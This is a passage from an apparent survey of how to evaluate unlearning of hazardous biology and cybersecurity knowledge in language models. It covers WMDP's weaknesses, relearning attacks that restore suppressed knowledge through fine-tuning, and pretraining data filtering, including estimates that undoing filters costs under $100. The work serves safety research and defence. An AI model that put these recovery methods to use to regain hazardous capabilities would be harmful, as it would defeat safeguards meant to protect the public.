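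The field as a whole also selects methods by their benchmark scores. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, and that papers using any of the five most popular benchmarks received more than 80% of the citations. The list may not be representative, but some papers in it tested unlearning only on WMDP, although the benchmark comes with a warning against doing so. *UnlearningSoup* combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one number, the square root of the average of their squares. This makes methods easy to rank, but it hides that the two corpora relate to their questions in very different ways.

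### Why keep a public test, and how to repair it

Before WMDP, developers mostly tested for dangerous knowledge in private, with narrow tests they ran by hand. Outsiders had no common measure for comparing ways to remove that knowledge. Thaker, Pal and Hu could find the problems described here only because WMDP's questions and corpora are public.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) prefers WMDP to other benchmarks, which focus on particular memorised texts, because WMDP tests whether a capability has been removed. TOFU and MUSE (a benchmark built from books and news articles) also require fine-tuning the model before unlearning, which can weaken its general abilities and make it harder to tell how much damage the unlearning did.

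Held-out questions would solve part of the problem. If researchers trained and tuned on one set of questions and tested on another only once, a low score could not come from memorised answers or a lucky search. Li and colleagues had a similar set of 122 private biology questions, and the RMU model's score fell on those too. But those questions were written by the same process as the public ones, so a method that detects the style of WMDP might well detect it in them too.

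People who did not work on WMDP should write the held-out questions, using their own sources and preferably another format. If unlearning lowered the score on these questions as much as on WMDP, its effect would clearly extend beyond WMDP's source papers and phrasing. The Virology Capabilities Test would be a step in this direction, though it comes from SecureBio, some of whose staff co-authored WMDP.

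Fixing the settings in advance is hard because the right values differ so much between models. Researchers could instead fix the procedure for choosing them. For example, they could tune a method to remove physics, for which Li and colleagues have built a test, then apply the same procedure to biology and report the first WMDP score they get. The scores would probably be worse than those from tuning on WMDP, but the test would be closer to the situation of a developer who has to remove knowledge that no public test covers.

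A list matching each biology question to its source paper would also let researchers compare questions whose papers were in the forget set with those whose papers were not. A similar fall in accuracy on both would suggest that the method disrupted the whole domain. But even a method that lowered accuracy equally on new questions by other authors might have suppressed the knowledge without removing it, because a model that has stopped using everything it knows about a subject will fail those questions too.

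## Removal or suppression: tests that try to bring the knowledge back

To tell removal from suppression, researchers try to bring the missing knowledge back, usually with a little extra training. If the knowledge returns, and the extra training could not have taught it, then it was still in the model.

### A definition that a test can use

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking how the weights would differ if a fact were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and every training document gave that year, training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was the true one.

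In symbols, let Y be the true answer (1948 or 1949), θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally likely answers it can't exceed 1 bit. If someone could use the unlearned weights to name the right year 90% of the time, the weights would still carry at least 0.53 bits. In a case of suppression the mutual information is above zero, but the model's ordinary answers don't show it.

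The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. An unlearning method need not stop a model from using general knowledge to rule out 1700 as the founding year, for example.

Mutual information covers every possible way of reading the weights, while a test covers only a few. If a test recovers the knowledge, the knowledge was only suppressed, but if the test fails, the knowledge may still be in the model. For example, researchers have restored answers from unlearned models by changing only the prompt, but a model that doesn't reveal the answers under the prompts they tried may still do so under another. Most published evaluations don't attempt any recovery, and according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they can detect suppression but can't verify forgetting.

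### Training on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget corpus and measure how quickly its score recovers. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline. Any model will learn facts it sees often enough, and nobody knows how fast recovery must be to show that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

In one version of the test, researchers choose facts that nobody could work out from one another and unlearn all of them. They then divide the facts at random into two groups, fine-tune the unlearned model on one group, and test it on the other. For instance, learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 gives no clue that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. If unlearning had removed both dates, relearning the first would not bring back the second. But if unlearning had only trained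 the model to withhold dates, fine-tuning it to give some of them might lead it to give the others too.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets of 785 questions each.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped so that the groups share little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining |
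| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

Many WMDP questions rely on the same piece of information or follow the same template, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, though most of those they dropped were probably independent enough to keep.

They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning texts were plain sentences, while the relearning and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on a single format. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%.

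They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. On all three datasets of pretrained facts it was above 88% for every method. The rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, but a model that guessed every answer would still have a rate of 36%. Measured from chance, the unlearned model in this example would have regained

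(61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25) ≈ 81%

of the original's advantage, which is still most of it. Sampling error adds at most about 5.5 points either way to each accuracy. Deeb and Roger also kept the best of several training runs, which pushes the recovered scores up slightly.

Heavier unlearning did not help much. When they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, the test still recovered the held-out dates. They also ran the test on the Zephyr-7B weights published by the RMU researchers and recovered most of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped.

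### Facts that the model learned in fine-tuning

In an early version of the paper, the unlearned birthdays could be recovered like the other unlearned facts. Then a reviewer for the machine learning conference ICLR asked about repeated names, and Deeb and Roger found that they had unintentionally included some invented people more than once, with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

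A rate below 35% is close to what a model that didn't know the birthdays would get. If the original model scored nearly 100% on them, guessing would give a rate of about 25%. Deeb and Roger also ran the extra training on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the test failed because it couldn't detect hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the information was still in the weights. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays of other invented people stayed at 82%. After the model had trained on some of the unlearned birthdays, it scored 83% on the rest. Because the test recovered facts that were still in the weights,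 its failure in the main experiment is reasonable evidence that two of the methods had removed the facts they targeted.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. They are cautious about this because they tried only one dataset taught by fine-tuning. The birthdays in it were both invented and taught late, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

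The result supports the worry that success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, since models learn about TOFU's invented authors in fine-tuning too. Ataee and Triantafillou draw a related distinction between untraining, which undoes the influence of a particular dataset, and unlearning, which removes a broader concept or ability. They place TOFU closer to untraining and WMDP with unlearning.

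Hubble, a set of models with eight billion weights pretrained from scratch, avoids part of this problem because it includes a control trained without the passages to forget. In the SHRED paper, Hu and colleagues measured how closely each model's continuation of one group of passages matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that had seen the passages scored 1.000 and the control 0.119. SHRED lowered the score to 0.113, while RMU left it at 0.850 and NPO at 0.964. But Hu and colleagues ran their relearning test only on TOFU, so it isn't known whether relearning would bring back the Hubble passages.

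### When the test teaches the answer

Relearning tests assume that the extra training doesn't give the model the answers. Feng and colleagues checked this with a multiple-choice version of TOFU, which has ten questions about each fictitious author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no hidden knowledge of the authors to recover.

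Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns across the questions. For example, a language model may give invented authors similar careers or write correct options in a recognisable style. If they split up questions about the same author, some of the gain could also come from clues about that person. An evaluator who saw this rise in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that unlearning had failed.

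They propose that an evaluation should put as little new information into the model as possible and anticipate the different ways people will use the model. They recommend that evaluators disclose how much information a test could have supplied and measure recovery in several formats.

Their own results show that the same model can pass one relearning test and fail another, depending on the format of the relearning material and the scoring method. They unlearned WMDP biology with two methods, one trained on multiple-choice questions and the other on articles, then fine-tuned each model on retain material in both formats. Knowledge generally returned after fewer examples when the relearning format matched the unlearning format. The relearned models came close to the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but recovered much less under cloze scoring, particularly after NPO.

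Extra training can teach a model new knowledge as well as recover what unlearning left behind. A control model retrained without the hazardous data can separate the two effects. Any rise in the control's score after the same extra training must come from the training material, so only the unlearned model's improvement beyond the control's is evidence of leftover knowledge.

Hu and colleagues applied this test to SHRED on the TOFU benchmark, using a model with one billion weights. They unlearned 400 question-answer pairs about invented authors, then fine-tuned each model on 40 of those pairs. The score is the average probability that a model assigns to the right answer.

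| Model | Rise after the same training | Rise beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

In the control, the training material alone explains about a third of SHRED's 0.15 rise, so not all of that rise is recovered knowledge. The material explains only a small part of RMU's rise, so RMU had clearly suppressed knowledge of the authors. SHRED's remaining 0.10 suggests that it left some trace of that knowledge too, though much less than RMU did.

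Several details complicate the comparison. If the score covers all 400 questions, including the 40 in the training set, a model could gain up to 0.10 just by memorising those 40. A control usually gives the right answers some probability by chance. An unlearned model that started below that level could rise partly by returning to it, so the final scores would be more informative than the increases. Hu and colleagues write that NPO and RMU both started near zero, but elsewhere in the paper RMU left the probability at 0.82 on these questions. It couldn't have risen by 0.67 from there, so the relearning test must have used a different RMU run. The questions also tested facts about authors that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the kind of facts that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

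*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a similar comparison for another method, DareU. Its test fine-tuned the models on the whole forget set, so every model saw the answers and only the speed of relearning was informative. DareU models relearned the facts about the invented authors more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the control.

### Relearning on WMDP

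WMDP has no retrained control for the models that researchers usually unlearn. This matters most in biology, where the forget corpus includes the papers that the questions came from. If an unlearned model scores higher on the biology questions after fine-tuning on that corpus, it may have recovered the knowledge or learned the answers from the papers. The cybersecurity corpus probably teaches the answers to only a small share of the cybersecurity questions, so a large rise there would be harder to attribute to learning the answers during the test.

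One way to tell removal from suppression is to retrain the model on text that avoids the tested topics. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and others on an RMU model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, down from 64.4% before unlearning. After training on a handful of samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%. It recovered 94% of the lost accuracy, or about 414 more correct answers. A handful of texts can't contain 414 answers, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

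Deeb and Roger's filtered questions are another solution, but shortcuts could still distort the results. In WMDP's biology questions, the longest option is correct nearly half the time. A model that trains on some of the questions might learn to favour long options and score higher on the rest, even if it knew no biology. Deeb and Roger's check with an untaught model doesn't rule this out, because they ran it only on the birthday questions, where every option is a year.

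Two results suggest that the effect is limited. The Years questions have only years as options, and accuracy on them recovered just as strongly. When EleutherAI trained its filtered model on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice items, the model's score on the robust biology questions rose by only two points. A control on the WMDP questions themselves is still needed, and a filtered model could serve as one if it received the same relearning as the unlearned model.

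### Unrelated training and ruined models

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject is even less likely to teach the model the hazardous knowledge. School arithmetic contains no virology, so if training on it raises a model's virology score, the training must have restored access to something the model already had. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can undo unlearning. An open-weight model could therefore regain the knowledge when someone fine-tunes it only to make a better customer service assistant.

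A rise in the WMDP score is still ambiguous if unlearning damaged the model. The model may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, and any sensible training might restore it. In that case, its MMLU score should rise too. If WMDP rises while MMLU stays level, the recovery is specific to the forgotten subject. Evaluators can also give the original model the same unrelated training to see how much its score changes.

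Damage to a model can also prevent a relearning test from detecting knowledge that remains. Ataee and Triantafillou gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same limited relearning on WMDP and measured how many points each regained, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Unlearned models | Points regained |
|---|---|
| Three that unlearning had barely changed | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Five with changes mostly confined to the subject, including RMU | 5.9 to 30.2 |
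| Three with severe general damage, including gradient ascent | 0 to 1.2 |

RMU regained 27.4 points and Adaptive RMU 30.2. Together with the drops in accuracy that the same paper reports for unlearning, these gains imply that both models returned to about 56%, close to the original model's accuracy. The models in the bottom row look the most resistant only because they had lost most of their general ability. The three in the top row had nothing to recover because unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

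A small rise after relearning is therefore a good sign only if the model scored low before relearning and still performs well elsewhere. Even severe damage does not always prevent recovery, since Deeb and Roger often recovered the facts after unlearning without a retain term. Because there was no retrained control, part of the 27 to 30 points could come from newly learned material, but a return to almost exactly the original score would be a strange coincidence if the model had been learning the subject afresh.

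### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Unlike relearning, some tests leave the model's weights unchanged and examine its activations. The most common is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the right answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the activations must contain information about the answer.

A probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, although other methods can still recover the knowledge. This fits how RMU works, because a probe can read only what the model computes for a given input, and the knowledge may sit in later layers that the scrambled activations don't engage.

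In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern across many questions instead. They argue that there is no definitive test of what a model knows, because retraining a control model is too expensive. They use the invented authors from TOFU as a subject the model certainly doesn't know and Harry Potter as one it certainly does.

One test runs the model on each question twice, once with the original wording and once without the identifying names, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference should reflect the person or thing in the question rather than the grammar. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The measure separated 96 Harry Potter questions from 100 TOFU questions in all ten models tested.

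The separation may have another cause. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since each has only 20. Differences for several unrelated people might scatter even if the model knew all of them. A fairer test would compare one famous person with one invented person. The evidence from unlearned models is also mixed, so the measure can't yet certify that a model has forgotten. Across about 45 of these models, the measure's correlation with one form of recovery had a magnitude of about 0.5, but the direction of the correlation changed with the form of recovery.

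*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* takes a different approach to the missing oracle, using two-layer networks simple enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. They can then check whether an unlearning method has deleted a concept or only inhibited its expression, and compare that with what fine-tuning brings back. Researchers could use such networks to find which recovery tests give false results, although a test that works on them may not work on a model with billions of weights.

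### Methods designed to survive relearning

Some researchers now build unlearning methods with the relearning test in mind. Xiao and colleagues began by asking why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations vary from one text to another, much more in some directions than in others. Ranking the directions by how much variation they account for gives a list of principal components, with a few dominant ones followed by many minor ones.

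Xiao and colleagues found that standard methods mostly change the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. It reverses much less of any change in the minor components. Their simplified mathematical model gives the share of a change that relearning reverses as approximately

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the amount of relearning and c is a constant. If relearning reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it would reverse only about 21% in a direction with a tenth of the variance, and about 2% in one with a hundredth.

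Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's design and a further filtered version of the deduplicated questions. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that acts on the model's feed-forward layers. They also added CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the weight updates.

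| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The best combination stayed near chance after relearning. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.6% on cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%, and from 25.9% to 30.9% on Years, where the original scored 68.4%. It lost almost nothing on MMLU, so general damage does not explain its resistance to relearning. These results are much better than any Deeb and Roger obtained on pretrained facts.

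Most of the improvement in biology came from CIR, which lowered the score after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU lowered it by another 3.3 points. If each score comes from a single held-out fifth of the questions, it is based on fewer than 157 questions and has a margin of error of at least about seven points, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. MCU's contribution is clearer in cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%, and in similar comparisons with RMU and CIR. The result also depends on how many directions MCU removes. With the smallest number tested, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%, higher than without MCU.

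A model can resist relearning even if the knowledge hasn't been removed. Under the formula, changes in the minor directions also reverse eventually, only more slowly, and a test of fixed length can't distinguish a slow return from no return. Xiao and colleagues reply that relearning can't reliably reconstruct the minor directions however long it lasts, because the training signals for them cancel out across examples. But their argument relies on a linear approximation of how the model learns.

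An unlearning method might also make the model harder to train in general. Deeb and Roger warn that some methods deliberately slow fine-tuning, which would make them look better on a relearning test without removing any knowledge from the weights. An evaluator could check for this by teaching the unlearned model new facts from the same field that were not targets of unlearning. If it learned them as quickly as the original model did, slow learning could not explain why it had failed to relearn the targeted facts.

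Slowing the recovery of knowledge may still be useful. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require full removal, and that making knowledge hard enough to reach could suffice. But it is difficult to show how hard the knowledge is to reach. Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning, and acknowledge that other routes to the knowledge, such as adversarial prompts, may need additional defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that two methods that had seemed to resist fine-tuning failed in nearly identical tests run with different random seeds.

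## Filtering before training: the closest thing to a control

Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data can supply the control that most relearning tests lack. A developer can release a filtered model as a safeguard, because its weights hold no hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover. Researchers can also train a filtered model alongside an otherwise identical unfiltered one and use the filtered model as a baseline.

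A developer who filters training data as a safeguard can discard more text than necessary, as long as the model stays useful. But a researcher who wants a control needs to discard what the unlearning method targets and little else. If the control also lacks knowledge of ordinary virology, an unlearned model that has correctly kept that knowledge will score above the control and appear to have failed.

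### How EleutherAI filtered its corpus

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* experiment, published in August 2025, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were half web text and half scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction-following examples. The filtered models trained on some text twice so that every model trained for equally long. One run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the runs came to $476,000, more than most academic groups can spend on a control.

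The filter had two stages. In the first, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget corpus for scientific terms that rarely appear in general writing. They then used the model to check that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them failed this stage. About 35 million documents in the pretraining corpus failed, or 8.42% of the total.

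In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents checked those that had failed the first stage and passed any that looked harmless. Because the forget corpus contains only scientific papers, while the web contains many other kinds of text, the researchers had a language model rewrite many of the papers as articles, lectures and exams. They set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it was given more than about a 1% probability of containing proxy knowledge.

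The main "weak" filter used this classifier only on the annealing text. For the first 500 billion tokens, the weak and strong filters both used only the blocklist, so they removed the same documents. Building and running the weak filter took 0.61% as much computation as training the model. Applying the classifier to the whole corpus raised that to 0.83%, about half of which was used to generate the classifier's training examples.

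The blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in a varied test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces". The researchers also tried a lenient version of the two-stage filter, which rejected a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. That version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. The filtered models are therefore controls for training without most writing on virology and related fields, which leaves a much larger gap than the one unlearning aims for.

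### What the filtered models kept

Removing 35 million documents did little harm to general ability. PIQA tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | – | – | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% |
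| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% |

The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA can hardly come from removing virology text, so these models' scores probably vary by several points for other reasons. The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU is small enough to be part of that variation.

There is less evidence about nearby knowledge. EleutherAI tested harmless biology with only MMLU's high school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. A filter that rejects most documents about viruses very likely keeps a model from learning ordinary virology too.

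Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised both the filtered and unfiltered models' scores on the robust biology questions by only about two points. It helped so little because the annealing text already contained 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instruction examples that includes many multiple-choice questions. The extra practice also lowered both models' MMLU scores by two to three points.

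### Training the filtered models on the missing material

EleutherAI then fine-tuned its models on the forget corpus for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The longest comparable test it lists from earlier work ran for 3,000 steps. All the models' WMDP scores rose, but the filtered models finished noticeably below the unfiltered one. An unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking returned to its original score after only a little of this training.

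The filtered model serves as the control because it shows how fast a model learns answers from the forget corpus when there is nothing to recover. The circuit-broken model regained its score far faster, which is evidence of knowledge that circuit breaking had only suppressed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject gave an even clearer result. The circuit-broken models' scores recovered quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

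The resistance is modest in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 in computing, and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The filtered models had not caught up by the end of the run, so that sum would recover only part of the lost score. But a run several times as long would also be cheap, and EleutherAI concedes that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can probably manage thousands. It expects good training text to be harder to get. WMDP's proxy material was already expensive to produce, and hazardous texts would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much such text an attacker would need.

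A filtered model's score can rise without the model learning the subject. In another experiment, the researchers tried to strengthen the filter's effect by training the model on false biology documents, which a language model had written by corrupting the forget papers. These documents were very unlikely to teach the model correct answers, yet they often raised its WMDP score. The researchers suspect that exposure to biology-like text helped the model guess from the options. If so, some of the gain from fine-tuning on the real papers may also come from better guessing.

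### When the answer is in the prompt

To measure how well a filtered model uses information in its prompt, EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the forget corpus and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that experts could answer from memory but other people could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

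Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and a model with both also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than a model with only one. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstracts supplied.

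How much this matters depends on who is using the model and what documents it can reach. EleutherAI points out that a person who has already found the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model with a search tool can find documents that its user would not have known to look for. The weakness could even be useful for closed models, since a developer could give a filtered model access to a specialist library only when it is working for trusted users. A low score on a closed-book test such as WMDP does not show how well the model would do if given the right paper.

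### A filter made from the benchmark's own papers

In this study, WMDP's biology forget corpus supplied the blocklist terms, the classifier's examples of proxy knowledge, the text for the relearning test and the abstracts for the open-book questions. The study measured the result with the WMDP questions, some of which came from the same papers. EleutherAI acknowledges that it did not try to settle where dangerous knowledge begins and took performance on WMDP as its target.

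The circularity is less damaging than when an unlearning method trains on the questions, because a list of 6,178 terms cannot pick out 1,273 facts from 410 million documents. The blocklist removed a whole field, so the model's failure on WMDP almost certainly extends to many questions outside the benchmark. Relearning on the forget corpus is also a harder test of the filter, because it gives the attacker text that covers the benchmark unusually well.

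The filter's terms come from scientific papers on certain topics, so they will catch other technical writing on those topics but may miss the same knowledge in plain language, or dangerous knowledge on topics the corpus leaves out. WMDP would not reveal either gap because its questions cover the same topics as the corpus. A blocklist this close to the questions will also remove leaked copies of them, so part of the fall in score could come from the model no longer seeing the test questions in training.

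Researchers could check for the first problem by building the blocklist from papers on some of WMDP's six biology categories and testing the model on the others. The Virology Capabilities Test is probably too hard to help, since an unfiltered model that scores 53% on WMDP would know so little of the virology it covers that filtering could barely lower its score.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Later in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored every document with a classifier, discarded those above a threshold, and pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model exceeded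 chance. By the formula for converting scores into knowledge, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to 8%. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general science.

Because there was so little knowledge to remove, the experiment is more informative about choosing a filter than about filtering itself. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a model write some, using WMDP questions for the harmful ones and MMLU questions for the harmless ones. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without any filter. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked much better.

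The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of a filter's effect, and the only sure way to measure that effect is to train a model. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each document whole. If a travel article has one paragraph on sourdough, a filter meant to remove baking must either discard the travel writing or keep the sourdough paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a method in which a classifier labels every token. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

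The study tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the related subject of biology, because the researchers could not afford models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering lost less ability in biology than models trained with document filtering. The largest models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine.

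To compare sizes, the researchers asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model the answer was about 30 times less with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token filtering. The second number needs care. Under the study's training recipe, computation grows with the square of a model's size, so the smallest model used about

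(61/1,800)² ≈ 1/870

of the largest one's computation. Unless the researchers also trained much smaller unfiltered models, the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation beyond their data. The trend behind it is more secure. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern between 50 million and 5 billion weights: as models grew, filtering cost them more of the removed abilities and still very little of the others.

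Roland and colleagues use models trained on filtered data only as a standard for judging their own method, GRAM. GRAM steers what a model learns about a subject into a removable part of the network, so one training run can produce versions with and without that part. The researchers report that the version without it closely matches a model trained on filtered data.

Filtering may not keep its advantage as models grow. The token-filtering study warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a few examples in its prompt. It also found that even a small increase in labelling errors makes a filter significantly less effective. In its discussion of GRAM, Anthropic says that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

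The small-model studies are less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance* about resistance to fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion weights, a document-filtered model needed only about 1.5 times as much medical text as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, although a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. In *DETER*, a document-filtered model with a billion weights caught up after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

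A novel's worth of text is too little to learn medicine from, so the way recovery was measured probably explains much of the difference. Both studies counted a model as recovered once it could predict the next word of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. A model can make much of that progress by learning vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests factual knowledge, which takes longer to learn. A figure for the amount of training needed for recovery is therefore meaningful only for the test used to define recovery.

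*DETER* also shows that a better safeguard can be a worse control. The researchers filtered the corpus, then interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to apply gradient ascent to some of the removed documents. At a billion weights, this raised the fine-tuning needed to catch up from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. The advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. But a model trained to do badly on medical text differs from one that never learned it. Its loss on medical questions before fine-tuning was far higher than the filtered model's, so a researcher who used it as the control would expect too much of unlearning.

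### Filtering in biological models

Some open-weight models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers often leave out viral sequences as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by comparing matched models, as EleutherAI had done for language models. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins, and tested them on tasks such as predicting how mutations affect a protein.

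The loss was concentrated in viral proteins and grew with model size. Scaling up improved mutation prediction on viral proteins only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The loss was also uneven across viruses, with a single family accounting for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden parts of viral sequences.

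Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to restore and needed a larger share of the pretraining text, whereas in the token-filtering study that share fell as models grew. This difference may arise partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. They trained only one model of each kind, and none of their scores measures the ability to cause harm.

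One of their tests shows why a fine-tuned filtered model should be compared with an unfiltered twin that has had the same fine-tuning. They gave the 3-billion-weight filtered model extra training on mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model was still 0.091 behind that fine-tuned twin, about four fifths of the original gap.

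Evo 2 is a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and no version trained without that filter exists for comparison. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested it with a framework called BioRiskEval. When they fine-tuned Evo 2 on several species of virus, it quickly became as good at predicting a related species it had not seen as it was at predicting harmless sequences from its original training. It improved little on viruses from a different genus, the level above species. The protection the filter gives therefore depends on how closely the data available for fine-tuning resemble the data that were removed.

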